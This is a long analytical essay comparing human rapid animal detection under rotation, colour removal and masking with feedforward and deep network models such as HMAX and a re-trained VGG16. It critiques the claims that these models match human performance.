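Guyonneau, Kirchner and Thorpe (2006), in *Animals roll around the clock*, tested whether people detect animals from the overall distribution of orientations in an image. They flashed two scenes at once, one on each side of the screen, rotated to 16 different angles, and asked people to look towards the one with an animal. These quick eye movements, called saccades, come sooner than any button press. Reaction times were similar at all angles, and accuracy was "remarkably stable". Guyonneau and colleagues conclude that people could not have been relying on the overall distribution of orientations, and suggest that they instead use small,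 local combinations of features that tend to occur only on animals.

Their title uses the term "rotation invariance", but stable accuracy and similar reaction times are better described as high tolerance. The finding is still the strongest evidence that people cope with rotated animals, partly because people make enough mistakes in this kind of task for a drop in accuracy to show. In a later experiment of the same design with upright pictures, *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012), people looked towards the animal on 80.9% of trials, with a median reaction time of 181 milliseconds. This kind of task can also detect an effect of inversion. In *Isolated face features are sufficient to elicit ultra-rapid and involuntary orienting responses* (2021), people made more errors when pictures of human faces were upside down, although their correct eye movements were no slower.

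The experiment does not rule out every shortcut based on overall statistics. Rotating a picture changes the orientation of its edges but not how much fine and coarse detail it contains, so a viewer who relied on the amount of fine detail, whatever its orientation, would also do equally well at all angles. *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images* tests that possibility more directly. The experimenters gave all their pictures the same Fourier spectrum, which is the strength of a picture's coarse and fine patterns at each orientation. This removed any difference in spectrum between animal pictures and others, but it also made the pictures look degraded. People still found the animals more often than chance. So did a monkey, which looked the right way on 68.5% of pictures it had not seen before, about as often as the people did or slightly more. Overall statistics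 therefore can't be the whole explanation, but these scores are far below the usual ones. The drop may come partly from the loss of a useful cue and partly from the damage to the pictures.

In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, Moerel and colleagues (2022) looked for the same tolerance in brain activity. They recorded electrical signals from the scalp while people viewed objects in eight orientations, at 5 or 20 pictures per second, and trained a program to identify the objects from these signals. Information about the object that was shared across orientations appeared less than 100 milliseconds after the picture but peaked at around 200 milliseconds, later than information tied to a single orientation. By then, people's eyes are often already moving towards an animal. Either the early, weaker signal is enough for finding an animal,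 or people use some cue that does not require identifying the object.

### Grey animals

Delorme and colleagues ran the main experiment comparing how people respond to colour and grey photographs. Ten people looked for animals and ten looked for food; seven did both tasks. Each picture appeared for 32 milliseconds, and viewers released a key and touched the screen if they saw the target. In each task, every viewer saw 400 new photographs, half in colour and half in grey, in random order so that nobody could adopt a special strategy for the grey ones.

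In the animal task, people got 95.7% of the colour pictures and 93% of the grey ones right, with mean reaction times of 420 and 424 milliseconds. In the food task, accuracy was 90.7% in colour and 89% in grey, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people were about 15 milliseconds slower on the grey pictures and found 5.9 percentage points fewer of the food targets, which they partly made up for by wrongly reporting food less often. Delorme and colleagues point out that colour is a better cue for food than for animals, since food is often yellow or orange and animals come in many colours.

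The title of Delorme and colleagues' paper says that rapid categorisation "does not rely on colour cues", and this seems right for the fastest responses. In both tasks, the earliest responses came just as early for grey pictures as for colour ones. Among the ten people in the animal task, slower people lost more accuracy without colour (a correlation of 0.81), and the fastest lost none. Delorme and colleagues suggest that quick answers may use only signals about lightness, which travel from the eye along a fast pathway that is nearly blind to colour and reach the visual cortex about 20 milliseconds before signals about colour. Slower answers can also use colour. Ten people are few for a correlation, but the food task gave a similar figure (0.72). Three monkeys, which answered much faster than people, also did as well on new grey pictures as on colour ones.

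On average, though, people scored 2.7 points lower on grey pictures in the animal task. This loss was statistically significant and larger than the one Rousselet and colleagues found after a half turn, but two of the ten people accounted for much of it. The experimenters divided the photographs into two sets at random, and all the viewers saw the same set in grey. If that set happened to contain a few harder pictures, some of the loss was not due to colour.

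### The trouble with stock photographs

Rousselet and colleagues and Delorme and colleagues both took their pictures from the Corel library, a commercial collection of professional photographs. Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013) point out in *Animal Detection in Natural Images* that a professional who photographs an animal usually puts it in the middle of the frame, in sharp focus, against a blurred background. The other pictures are mostly landscapes, which are sharp all over. A viewer could therefore guess that a picture with a blurred background contains an animal.

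Zhu and colleagues compared Corel pictures with a newer collection, the All Natural Images Database (ANID). Its photographs are large, and the animal takes up only a small part of each, so experimenters can cut one piece with the animal and another without it from the same scene. The grass, light and focus are much the same in both pieces. People who relied only on blur or background would fail on these pictures.

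In the first experiment, people had to look towards whichever of two pictures contained an animal, as in the study by Guyonneau and colleagues. They were right more often with the newer pictures (89%) than with the stock ones (80%). Colour made no overall difference: accuracy was 84.5% in colour and 85.2% in grey, with reaction times of 170 and 174 milliseconds. The comparison is rather loose because 18 people saw only colour pictures and 16 other people saw only grey ones. Each group did two sessions. The colour group was ahead by 2 points in the first session (not a significant difference) and behind by 3 in the second.

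In the second experiment, 34 new people saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds. Sixteen of them released a mouse button when they saw an animal, and the other 18 pressed one of two buttons for "animal" or "no animal". Everyone saw both colour and grey pictures. This time people were less accurate with grey pictures, but they also answered faster, typically by 17 to 28 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues accept that the lower accuracy and the faster answers may be connected, since people who hurry make more mistakes.

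They argue that the stock photographs led earlier researchers to underestimate the value of colour. Colour pictures produced a larger and earlier response in the recorded brain signals, and in the first experiment the difference appeared sooner with the newer pictures. The accuracy scores support the argument less well. Here are the results for the 16 people who released a button, with d′ calculated from the group averages.

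| Pictures | Animals found | Other pictures correctly ignored | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, colour | 94.6% | 93.6% | 3.13 |
| Stock, grey | 92.6% | 90.0% | 2.73 |
| Newer, colour | 89.8% | 92.3% | 2.70 |
| Newer, grey | 85.4% | 93.9% | 2.60 |

On the newer pictures, people missed many more animals when colour was removed, but they also gave fewer false alarms, so they had mostly become more reluctant to answer "animal". Their ability to tell pictures with animals from pictures without them fell by only 0.1 in d′, compared with 0.4 on the stock pictures. The other 18 people showed the same pattern with smaller differences (0.06 against 0.16). The scores in this experiment therefore give no evidence that the stock photographs hid the value of colour. They do show that animals are harder to spot, one picture at a time, when the background provides no clues.

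The problem with the library may matter more for rotation, because rotating a picture leaves a sharp animal sharp and a blurred background blurred. People who relied on blur would seem very tolerant of rotation without recognising rotated animals at all, and a network that had learned the same cue would seem to match them. Zhu and colleagues' first experiment shows that people don't need this cue to find upright animals. But Zhu and colleagues did not rotate their pictures, so people may be less tolerant of rotation when only the animal can guide them.

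### How close people come to invariance

People detect animals only slightly worse when photographs are rotated or grey. In the button experiments, a half turn reduced accuracy for animals by 1 to 2 points and slowed responses to them by about 10 milliseconds, and removing colour reduced accuracy by up to about 3 points. Networks need to keep their losses this small to match people.

The small losses partly reflect a ceiling effect, since people get about 96% of the upright pictures right. The 1.5-point loss after a half turn means that errors rose by 40%, from 3.7% to 5.2%. In Delorme and colleagues' animal task, errors rose by more than 60%, from 4.3% to 7%. The half turn also lowered d′ by 0.35. If it did the same on harder pictures, where a person starts at 80% with no preference for either answer, accuracy would drop to about 75%, a loss of 5 points instead of 1.5. This is only an illustration,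 because it is unknown whether the loss in d′ would stay the same on harder pictures.

A backward mask would make the task harder, but neither Rousselet and colleagues nor Delorme and colleagues used one. Bacon-Macé, Macé and colleagues (2005) varied the delay between an animal picture and a mask, and found that accuracy rose quickly with the delay and levelled off at around 40 to 60 milliseconds. An earlier mask would keep accuracy below its ceiling. It would also test Rousselet and colleagues' explanation, because if evidence builds up more slowly for an inverted animal, an early mask should lower accuracy more for inverted pictures than for upright ones.

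Two other findings suggest caution about extending these results beyond the detection of animals. In the 2012 eye-movement experiment, people who had to look towards a vehicle were right only 63.2% of the time, and their fastest eye movements tended to go to the animal in the other picture. Animals seem to draw the eye more than vehicles do, so people's tolerance for rotated animals may not hold for other objects. The second finding comes from change detection, in which people look for the one thing that differs between two versions of a scene. *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals* (2016) describes an earlier study by New and colleagues in which people noticed changes to animals sooner than changes to man-made objects, but not when the pictures were upside down. That study used only 14 images, so the lack of a difference for upside-down pictures is weak evidence. Still, it suggests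 that people can detect an inverted animal quickly while losing some of the other advantages that an upright one gives them.

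## A feedforward model of the visual cortex tested on rotated photographs (2007)

In *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007) used a computer model with only a forward pass to test whether a single pass is enough to find animals in photographs. They gave the model and people the same photographs, including rotated ones, a direct comparison that Jérémie and Perrinet never made. Much larger networks now outperform the model, but the experiment still shows what we can and can't conclude when a network's results match people's.

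### Templates and maxima

The model extends Hubel and Wiesel's account of the primary visual cortex. In that account, a simple cell responds to an edge at one angle in one place. A complex cell collects signals from several simple cells, so it responds to the same edge anywhere in a small region. Serre and colleagues repeat this pair of steps up to the temporal lobe.

The input is a grey picture, 256 pixels wide. The first layer has filters for edges and bars at four orientations and several sizes. Layers of complex and simple units then alternate.

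A simple unit in the later layers compares its inputs, x₁ to xₙ, with a stored pattern, w₁ to wₙ. Its response is

y = exp(−[(w₁ − x₁)² + … + (wₙ − xₙ)²] / 2σ²)

The unit adds up the squared differences between its inputs and the stored values. Its response is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 along a bell-shaped curve as the mismatch grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.

A complex unit simply passes on its strongest input:

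y = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

A complex unit takes its inputs from simple units that have the same stored pattern but slightly different positions and sizes. Its response therefore stays about the same when an animal moves a little or comes a little closer.

Nothing in this design does the same for rotation. Suppose a simple unit has one input for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, a stored pattern of (1, 0), and σ = 0.5. A vertical edge gives a response of 1. A quarter turn changes the inputs to (0, 1), and the response drops to about 0.02. The complex units don't correct this, because none of them takes a maximum over orientations. A half turn disrupts the responses less, since vertical edges stay vertical. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) describes a later variant that also pools over limited in-plane rotations.

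The model learned in two stages. First, Serre and colleagues showed it 1,000 unlabelled photographs from the web, and each simple unit in the middle layers stored the pattern that some patch of a photograph produced. Then only the top of the model learned the task. Its last simple layer stored whole examples of pictures with and without animals, and a final unit learned how much weight to give each one. If the weighted sum of that layer's responses is positive, the answer is "animal".

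### The same photographs for people and model

Serre and colleagues assembled 1,200 grey photographs, half of which contained an animal. They sorted the animal pictures into four groups of 150: heads, bodies that fill the frame, animals at middle distance, and small or grouped animals in wide scenes. The pictures without animals showed natural and man-made scenes at matching distances. Jérémie and Perrinet later used the same set to check their re-trained network.

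Each picture appeared for 20 milliseconds, followed by a 30-millisecond blank and then a noise mask. Twenty-four people pressed one key for "animal" and another for "no animal". The model learned from a random half of the pictures and classified the other half, and Serre and colleagues averaged its results over 20 such splits.

People got about 80% right and the model 82%. Both did best when the animal's body filled the frame and worst when the animal was far away. Serre and colleagues had not adjusted any part of the model to fit the human scores. Two simpler programs, trained on the same pictures, did worse but still beat chance, which was 50%. One summarised the orientations and scales across the whole picture and scored 75%, and the other used textures and scored 62%.

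How closely people match the model depends on the timing of the mask. Serre and colleagues varied the delay with 21 other people, who found 59% of the animals when the mask followed the picture immediately, 79% with the 50-millisecond delay, 86% with 80 milliseconds and 91% with no mask. The model found 82%. Some delay was bound to give a match, since people's scores rose past the model's, but it is more informative that the match came at about 50 milliseconds. Serre estimates in his 2006 thesis, *Learning a Dictionary of Shape-Components in Visual Cortex*, that a signal needs 40 to 60 milliseconds to travel between two of the higher visual areas and back. A mask at 50 milliseconds should therefore block most feedback, leaving people with little more than the forward pass that the model has.

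For each picture, Serre and colleagues also compared the share of people who answered "animal" with the share of the model's runs that did. The correlation was 0.71 for heads, 0.84 for bodies that filled the frame, 0.71 for middle distances and 0.60 for distant animals. Like the agreement that Jérémie and Perrinet report, these figures are high partly because both people and the model got most pictures right.

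### Quarter turns and half turns

Fourteen more people then saw the pictures upright, turned by 90 degrees and turned by 180 degrees. Serre and colleagues gave the model the same three versions without re-training it, so it had learned the task from upright pictures only. The thesis gives the results as d′:

| Pictures | People, upright | People, 90° | People, 180° | Model, upright | Model, 90° | Model, 180° |
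|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2.28 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.99 |
| Bodies filling the frame | 2.39 | 2.13 | 2.01 | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.07 |
| Middle distance | 2.13 | 1.75 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Far away | 1.71 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 0.99 | 1.25 |

Averaged over the four groups, people's d′ fell by about 0.34 after a quarter turn and 0.33 after a half turn, while the model's fell by 0.31 and 0.21. People's accuracy fell from 82% to about 78% after either turn, and the model's fell from about 82% to 77% after a quarter turn and 79% after a half turn. By these averages, the model tolerated rotation as well as people did, though it was not trained on any rotated pictures.

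The model matches people less closely within the groups. Turning heads upside down lowered d′ by 0.33 for people and only 0.06 for the model. A quarter turn of animals at middle distance lowered it by 0.38 for people and 0.60 for the model. With only 14 people, each human score has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so these differences may be chance. Both people and the model had the most trouble with distant animals turned on their side, and Serre suspects that the background matters more in these pictures.

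The human results also help show whether a half turn lowers people's d′ as much on harder pictures, which Rousselet and colleagues' experiment left open. The pictures here were harder and masked, and d′ fell by nearly the same amount as in that experiment, but accuracy fell by almost 4 points instead of 1.5. People also took 12 to 15 milliseconds longer to respond correctly to rotated animals, close to the 13 milliseconds that Rousselet and colleagues found.

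### Why a two-way choice is forgiving

The model's units have no built-in tolerance of rotation. Serre and colleagues suggest that the model probably coped with rotated images because a patch of a rotated animal is still more similar to a patch of an upright animal than to a patch of something else. For example, an outline is still curved and furry when turned on its side. They report no measurements of these similarities.

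The explanation fits how the model reaches its answer. Suppose an upright dog produces a response of 0.8 from the stored animals and 0.3 from the stored pictures without animals, and the final unit subtracts the second from the first. The result is 0.5, and anything above zero means "animal". If rotation cuts the first response to 0.5, the result falls to 0.2, so the answer is still right.

With more categories, the same loss could easily change the answer. A sideways dog would have to resemble the stored dogs more than the stored cats and bears, and patches of fur may not be enough to tell them apart. So a network can seem very tolerant of rotation in an animal-detection task even though rotation changes its internal responses a great deal. The task is therefore weak evidence for invariance inside the network and a poor guide to how the network would do with finer categories.

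*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tested finer categories, using photographs rotated by 90 degrees and a network trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. Accuracy fell by 45% for hoofed mammals and 39% for aquatic birds, but only 4% for invertebrates. The training photographs showed invertebrates at many angles and most hoofed mammals in the same pose. Mistaking a horse for a dog counted as an error here, but would have been correct in Serre and colleagues' test because both are animals.

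A two-way task can also be done using cues that have little to do with recognising an animal. In *Edge co-occurrences can account for rapid categorization of natural versus animal images*, Perrinet and Bednar (2015) extracted the edges from animal and non-animal pictures in the same set and recorded how pairs of edges lay relative to each other. Pictures with animals had more curved and converging pairs, and the others had more pairs in a straight line. A simple classifier that used only these statistics did about as well as people and the 2007 model had. Rotating a picture doesn't change the statistics, because both edges of a pair turn together. Perrinet and Bednar think people may use this cue, because the 50 non-animal pictures that people most often mistook for animal pictures had similar edge statistics to real animal pictures.

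It can't be the only cue people use, though. A classifier that relied on it alone would do equally well on turned pictures, while people's d′ fell by about a third of a unit after either turn. As a sharper test, Perrinet and Bednar propose finding animal and non-animal pictures with matching edge statistics, which they predict people would struggle to tell apart at a glance.

The source of the pictures may have helped as well. The animal pictures came from the Corel stock library, so Zhu and colleagues' warning about blurred backgrounds applies here too. Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues had already found signs of the same problem in stock photographs in *Animal detection in natural scenes* (2010). The pictures without animals came from a separate collection, and because the model trained on half of the set, it could have learned other differences between the two collections. Serre and colleagues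 cropped the animal pictures at random offsets so that the animal was not always in the centre, but this does not remove differences in focus.

### Which depth fits people best

By 2016 networks had many more layers and far higher accuracy, but it was no longer clear that they resembled people more closely. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016), in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, compared people with each layer of three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19). They collected 2,100 grey photographs from ImageNet and recruited 281 people online. Each photograph appeared for 50 milliseconds without a mask. People had half a second to answer and got 77.4% right.

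Eberhardt and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's output alone to separate animal pictures from others. Accuracy rose steadily with depth, reaching 95% at the top of VGG16 and 97% after further training on the animal task. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, which may have included some of the pictures, but that is unlikely to explain a lead of almost 20 points.

Agreement with people followed a different pattern. The classifier draws a boundary between the two classes, and a picture's distance from that boundary measures the classifier's confidence, with a negative sign if the answer is wrong. Eberhardt and colleagues correlated this signed distance with the share of people who had classified the picture correctly. The correlation peaked at 0.38 at the twelfth of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers, then fell in later layers. The other networks also peaked at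 around 70% of their depth. Two random samples of the human data correlated at 0.74, so even the best layer matched people much less closely than people matched each other.

When Eberhardt and colleagues correlated the answers without separating out correctness, the same layer scored 0.83. The 2007 correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 didn't separate out correctness either, so they probably overstate the overlap between the pictures that were hard for people and those that were hard for the model.

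Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that people rely on features of intermediate complexity when they have to answer quickly, though the correlation with people peaked late in the network. With a longer deadline, the correlation rose slightly for middle and top layers alike, rather than shifting toward the deeper layers. The top of VGG16 did better than people on snakes, worms and camouflaged animals, while people did better on typical views such as a cat facing the camera. Eberhardt and colleagues did not rotate any pictures, and they leave open whether the middle layers fit people better because of their complexity or their invariance.

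### What deeper networks changed

Deep networks have replaced the 2007 model as a leading account of both recognition and the brain. In *HMAX Strikes Back*, a paper from Serre's own group, Pant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) say that deep networks classify images much better than models of this family and also fit recordings from the visual cortex better. Most of these networks learn their filters from large sets of labelled pictures, without using measurements of neurons.

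Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that, as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey temporal lobe increasingly well until they reached about 70% accuracy, when they explained roughly half of the variation. Beyond that point, the fit declined as accuracy rose. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, found a similar trade-off when they compared which parts of a picture mattered to people and to 84 networks. Training networks to rely on the regions that people use reversed the trade-off and also improved accuracy. A modern network that matches people's scores on rotated animals may therefore do so in a quite different way from people.

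Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues, in *Beyond neural predictivity*, rebuilt the older design with trainable filters and many more layers, and its accuracy on ImageNet was comparable to that of widely used convolutional networks. They then trained networks on objects at one size and tested them at others. The rebuilt model, which still pools over sizes, kept its accuracy, while the standard networks lost a good deal of theirs. The study did not test rotation, but it shows that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures can differ sharply in how well they tolerate changes to those pictures.

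## An ImageNet network re-trained to detect animals (2022–2023)

Jérémie and Perrinet re-trained VGG16, an ordinary deep network that learns its filters from labelled photographs, on the task people had done in the animal-detection experiments. They then tested it on flipped, grey and rotated pictures. They tested no people, so whether the network matches people depends on which older human results it is compared with.

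### Building the task

Jérémie and Perrinet argue that choosing among a thousand labels suits a computer better than a person, who would have to know and remember them all. They consider a yes-or-no question about animals closer to what human vision has to do. They built the task from WordNet, whose links between words let a program collect every ImageNet label that names a kind of animal. They counted 397 such labels in an earlier version of the paper, *Ultra-fast image categorization in vivo and in silico* (2022). Pictures with these labels were the targets, and pictures with other labels were the distractors, which should contain no animal. People did not count as animals.

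The study used 2,000 pictures for training, 800 for choosing the training settings and 1,200 for the final test. Half of each set showed animals, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each percentage point in the results below is 12 test pictures.

They also built an artifact task, in which the target is any man-made object, such as an umbrella, and a control task whose targets came from 500 labels drawn at random. A re-trained network scored only about 64% on the random task, so re-training cannot teach it every grouping equally well. It can learn to detect animals because they have something in common in VGG16's features.

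### Five versions of one network

The simplest version, called "the original network" below, needs no re-training. It adds up the probabilities that VGG16 gives to the animal labels and classifies an image as "animal" if the sum is above 50%.

The other versions have a new last layer with a single output. In one, Jérémie and Perrinet trained only this layer, and in another they trained all the layers, starting from the original weights. They used no altered pictures to re-train either version.

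In the two remaining versions, again only the last layer was trained, but on altered copies of the pictures. For the custom version, the program rotated every picture by a random angle. It also flipped pictures horizontally, flipped them vertically and converted them to grey, each with a probability of one half. For the AutoAugment version, the program used a ready-made function that draws from sixteen kinds of alteration and applies them at random strengths.

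| Version | Unaltered | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Grey | Photographs from 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Last layer re-trained | 97% | 97% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| All layers re-trained | 96% | 96% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| Last layer, custom alterations | 97% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Last layer, AutoAugment | 95% | 95% | 93% | 93% | 88% |

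The last column shows accuracy on the 1,200 grey photographs that Serre and colleagues showed to people and to their own model. A sixth network, with the same design but random starting weights, reached only 64% on the unaltered pictures. Jérémie and Perrinet attribute this to the limits they set on computing time. Two thousand pictures are also very few for training a network of this size from scratch.

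The original network did at least as well as every re-trained version in each column, so re-training did not make VGG16 better at finding animals in upright, flipped or grey pictures. Jérémie and Perrinet describe the ImageNet pictures as the dataset the original network had trained on, so memory probably helped it on those. Re-training helped only with rotated pictures.

### What re-training changed

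Random rotation cut the original network's accuracy from 99% to 85% for animals and from 98% to 83% for artifacts. When Jérémie and Perrinet tested rotations from −180 to +180 degrees, only the two versions trained on altered pictures stayed accurate throughout. The AutoAugment version averaged 91%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the preprint, a network re-trained in nearly the same way averaged 90%.

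The original network lost 14 points on average under rotation, but the loss depends on the angle. A half turn combines a horizontal flip, which did not lower this network's accuracy, with a vertical flip, which lowered it by 3 points, so its accuracy after a half turn should be close to 96%. Accuracy also peaks at every multiple of 90 degrees. Since the average is 85%, accuracy at some of the angles in between must be well below that. Rotating a picture by those angles also blurs it and leaves empty corners, so part of the 14-point loss probably has nothing to do with the animal's orientation.

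According to Jérémie and Perrinet, training on rotated pictures helps because a rotated picture activates different filters, and a network that has not learned those filters cannot generalise to it. This can't fully explain their own results, because the filters stayed frozen in both of the versions that tolerated rotation. Re-training changed only the last layer, which has about 4,100 of VGG16's 138 million weights. So VGG16's existing filters must already respond differently to a rotated animal than to a rotated landscape, and re-training adjusted the last layer to use that difference.

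In an invented example, a network has two features. One responds to the outline of a standing animal, with a value of 3 for an upright animal and 0 for one on its side. The other responds to fur, with a value of 2 for both animals. Both features are 0 for an empty landscape. The last layer multiplies each value by 1, adds the results and answers "animal" if the total is above 2.5. The upright animal gets 5 and the sideways one gets 2, so the network misses the sideways one. Retraining the last layer on rotated copies might change the weights to 0.5 for the outline and 2 for the fur, while leaving the features unchanged. The upright animal then gets 5.5 and the sideways one gets 4, so the network detects both.

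A last layer trained to ignore some features also loses any useful information they carry. This may be why the AutoAugment version scored 2 points lower on unaltered pictures than the version whose last layer was trained only on unaltered ones, and 6 points lower on the photographs from 2007. The custom version scored 3 points lower on those photographs but no lower on the ImageNet pictures.

It is less clear how much rotation the AutoAugment version was trained on. With PyTorch's standard settings, AutoAugment rotates a picture by at most 30 degrees. If Jérémie and Perrinet kept those settings, the network handled quarter and half turns that were absent from its re-training. The other alterations, such as shearing and changes of colour and contrast, may have led the last layer to rely on features that survive many kinds of distortion. That would fit their finding that the AutoAugment version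 tended to tolerate rotation slightly better than the custom version, whose training pictures were always rotated.

Another possible explanation for the gain is that rotation made the original network answer "animal" too rarely or too often. Its cut-off is fixed at 50%, whereas a new last layer can correct such a bias. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would show whether this happened, and whether the network errs in the same direction as people, who mainly gave more false alarms when Rousselet and colleagues turned the pictures upside down.

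### How many layers it takes

Jérémie and Perrinet then removed up to twelve of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers, starting from the deep end, and re-trained each shortened network with AutoAugment. Removing layers reduced accuracy on upright pictures surprisingly little. In the preprint, accuracy fell slightly when the first layer was removed, stayed flat until eight were gone, and fell again after that. They compare this accuracy with that of the 2007 model, which they put at 84%. Removing eight layers cut the processing time per picture from 5.7 to 2.7 milliseconds.

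They conclude that a few layers are enough for rapid categorisation, which challenges the belief that recognition needs a long sequence of processing steps. Their rotation results weaken this conclusion. With eight layers removed, the network's average accuracy over all angles was 73%, against 91% for the full network, and it varied about twice as much from angle to angle. If the shortened network scored around 84% on upright pictures, rotation lowered its accuracy by about 11 points, compared with only 4 for the full network.

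With only five layers left, each value in the final feature maps depends on a patch of the picture about 24 pixels wide, compared with 196 pixels after thirteen layers. Such a patch can hold some fur or the edge of a leg, but not a whole animal. People tolerate rotation well even when they see a picture for only 20 milliseconds, so a five-layer network is a poor model of them, however well it does on upright pictures. Eberhardt and colleagues, using a different method, found that the twelfth layer of VGG16 agreed best with people, which is compatible with this result.

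In another test, Jérémie and Perrinet cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. Accuracy held up when the squares were 64 pixels wide, which splits a 256-pixel picture into 16 pieces. With 32-pixel squares, it dropped sharply for networks of every depth. They infer that the full network relies on features between 32 and 64 pixels wide, but say this needs further study. Networks of medium depth did better than the deepest ones on the shuffled pictures, which suggests that the deepest layers depend more on how the parts fit together.

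The result helps explain why the network tolerates rotation. If it mostly needs pieces of animal about a quarter of the picture wide, it matters little that a rotation moves the head from the top left to the bottom right. The network only has to recognise the pieces at the new angle. Guyonneau and colleagues proposed something similar for people, that they find animals from small, local combinations of features. These experiments don't show whether people cope with the same shuffled pictures. Jérémie and Perrinet suggest using the features of the shallow networks to design pictures for a test of this.

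### Animals against what?

How hard it is to detect animals depends on what the other pictures show. Most of ImageNet's non-animal labels name man-made objects, so a network can correctly reject most pictures without animals by recognising artifacts. As evidence of this, Jérémie and Perrinet found that their animal and artifact networks tended to give opposite answers to the same picture, and that combining the two outputs gave better accuracy than either alone.

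They then built a stricter set in which the distractors showed neither animals nor man-made objects. The animal network's accuracy stayed above 80% but fell, especially on images without an animal. So some of its 95% accuracy on the original set came from telling animals apart from man-made objects such as umbrellas.

This could make the network look more tolerant of rotation than it is. Man-made objects often have long straight edges and smooth surfaces, whatever their angle, so a network could still reject a tilted bookcase even if it failed to recognize tilted animals. In the preprint, the bias persisted when the pictures were rotated. The rotation scores come from the original mixture, and a test on the stricter one would show how much of the tolerance remains when artifacts can't raise the score.

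The human experiments used different mixtures of images. Serre and colleagues divided their distractors equally between natural and man-made scenes. Eberhardt and colleagues did much the same with natural scenes and man-made objects, and made sure that half of their animals were not mammals. Half of Rousselet and colleagues' distractors showed people. A fair comparison of the network with any of these groups would use the pictures that group saw.

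### The human score of 80%

Jérémie and Perrinet directly compared their networks with people on only one set of pictures, the photographs from 2007. People had scored 80% on them, and the networks scored between 88% and 95%. The AutoAugment version was the least accurate of the networks, so it came closest to the human score.

Human accuracy depends on the test conditions. In the experiments of Serre and colleagues, people's overall performance with the brief, masked display was only about 5% lower than without a mask. Eberhardt and colleagues gave one group of people half a second, one second or two seconds to respond. Accuracy rose from 74% with half a second to 84% with one second, and did not rise further with two. The reported human accuracy on the 2007 photographs also changed between versions of the preprint, from about 90%, the same as the network's, to 80%.

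A network, by contrast, takes in every pixel at full precision and without interruption. Kul and Wills defend brief, masked displays as fair because they largely restrict people to the forward pass. That is a good reason to use a mask, but a mask also gives people less time to collect evidence from the picture, and the network has no equivalent limit. Human accuracy can fall anywhere between about 75% and 95% depending on the version of the task, so we learn little from a network's accuracy falling in this range.

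This also undermines Jérémie and Perrinet's description of the original network as "on par with human performance" after random rotation had cut its accuracy from 99% to 85%. The human scores are for upright pictures, so they do not reflect a similar drop.

Jérémie and Perrinet cite two human studies for their conclusion that the networks tolerate rotations, reflections and grey as people do. The 1996 experiment by Thorpe, Fize and Marlot established how fast people detect animals but did not compare altered pictures with unaltered ones. Rousselet and colleagues tested half turns. Experiments by Guyonneau and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Delorme and colleagues provide evidence on other angles and on grey pictures. Jérémie and Perrinet cite some of this work elsewhere in the paper, but they did not compare the size of the networks' losses with the size of people's.

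### Do they miss the same animals?

Equal losses would be stronger evidence that the network resembles people if both also failed on the same pictures. Jérémie and Perrinet report a correspondence of about 0.84 between people and the AutoAugment version on the 2007 photographs. If this is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong, it amounts to a kappa of about 0.41. However, they describe it as a correspondence "in their correct predictions", which could mean something else.

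If the assumption holds, people and the network were both right on 912 of the 1,200 photographs and both wrong on 96. Only the network was right on 144, and only people were right on 48. If the errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 29. People also missed two thirds of the photographs that the network missed, compared with a fifth of all the photographs. Because the accuracies differ, kappa could not have been higher than 0.71 even if people had missed every photograph that the network missed.

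With 1,200 pictures, the large-sample formula gives an interval from 0.34 to 0.49. This sampling error is modest, and the assumption matters more. If 0.84 is instead the share of the network's correct answers that people also got right, kappa is about 0.26. The human answer could also be a majority vote of the 24 viewers, which would probably be more accurate than a typical viewer. If that vote was right on 90% of the pictures and agreement was 0.84, kappa would be only 0.18. All three values are above zero, but they range from weak to moderate agreement. A single value this uncertain is not enough to show that VGG16 is more human-like than another network.

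Even the highest estimate, a kappa of 0.41, needs careful interpretation. Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and the convolutional network ResNet-50. A kappa of 0.41 would put VGG16 closer to people than people were to each other in that experiment. The different pictures probably explain much of the gap between the two results. The 2007 set runs from close-ups of heads to tiny animals in wide scenes, and almost any observer will find the tiny ones harder. That alone raises kappa, whether or not the observers use the same features. Calculating kappa within each of the four distance groups would show how much agreement remains.

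Jérémie and Perrinet ran their re-trained networks only on the upright, grey versions of Serre and colleagues' photographs. Serre's team had also shown people these pictures after quarter turns and half turns. Running the networks on the rotated versions would have directly tested the claim about rotation, by comparing the losses and errors of people and networks on identical pictures.

### Comparing the losses

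Without that test, the best available comparison is between the size of the networks' losses and that of people's losses in earlier experiments. The d′ values for the networks, and for people viewing grey pictures, assume that the observer favours neither answer.

| Observer and change | Before | After | Loss in points | Fall in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, half turn, no mask | 96.3% | 94.8% | 1.5 | 0.35 |
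| People, half turn, masked | 82% | 78% | 4 | 0.33 |
| Original network, vertical flip | 99% | 96% | 3 | 1.2 |
| AutoAugment version, vertical flip | 95% | 93% | 2 | 0.3 |
| Original network, random rotation | 99% | 85% | 14 | 2.6 |
| AutoAugment version, average over angles | 95% | 91% | 4 | 0.6 |
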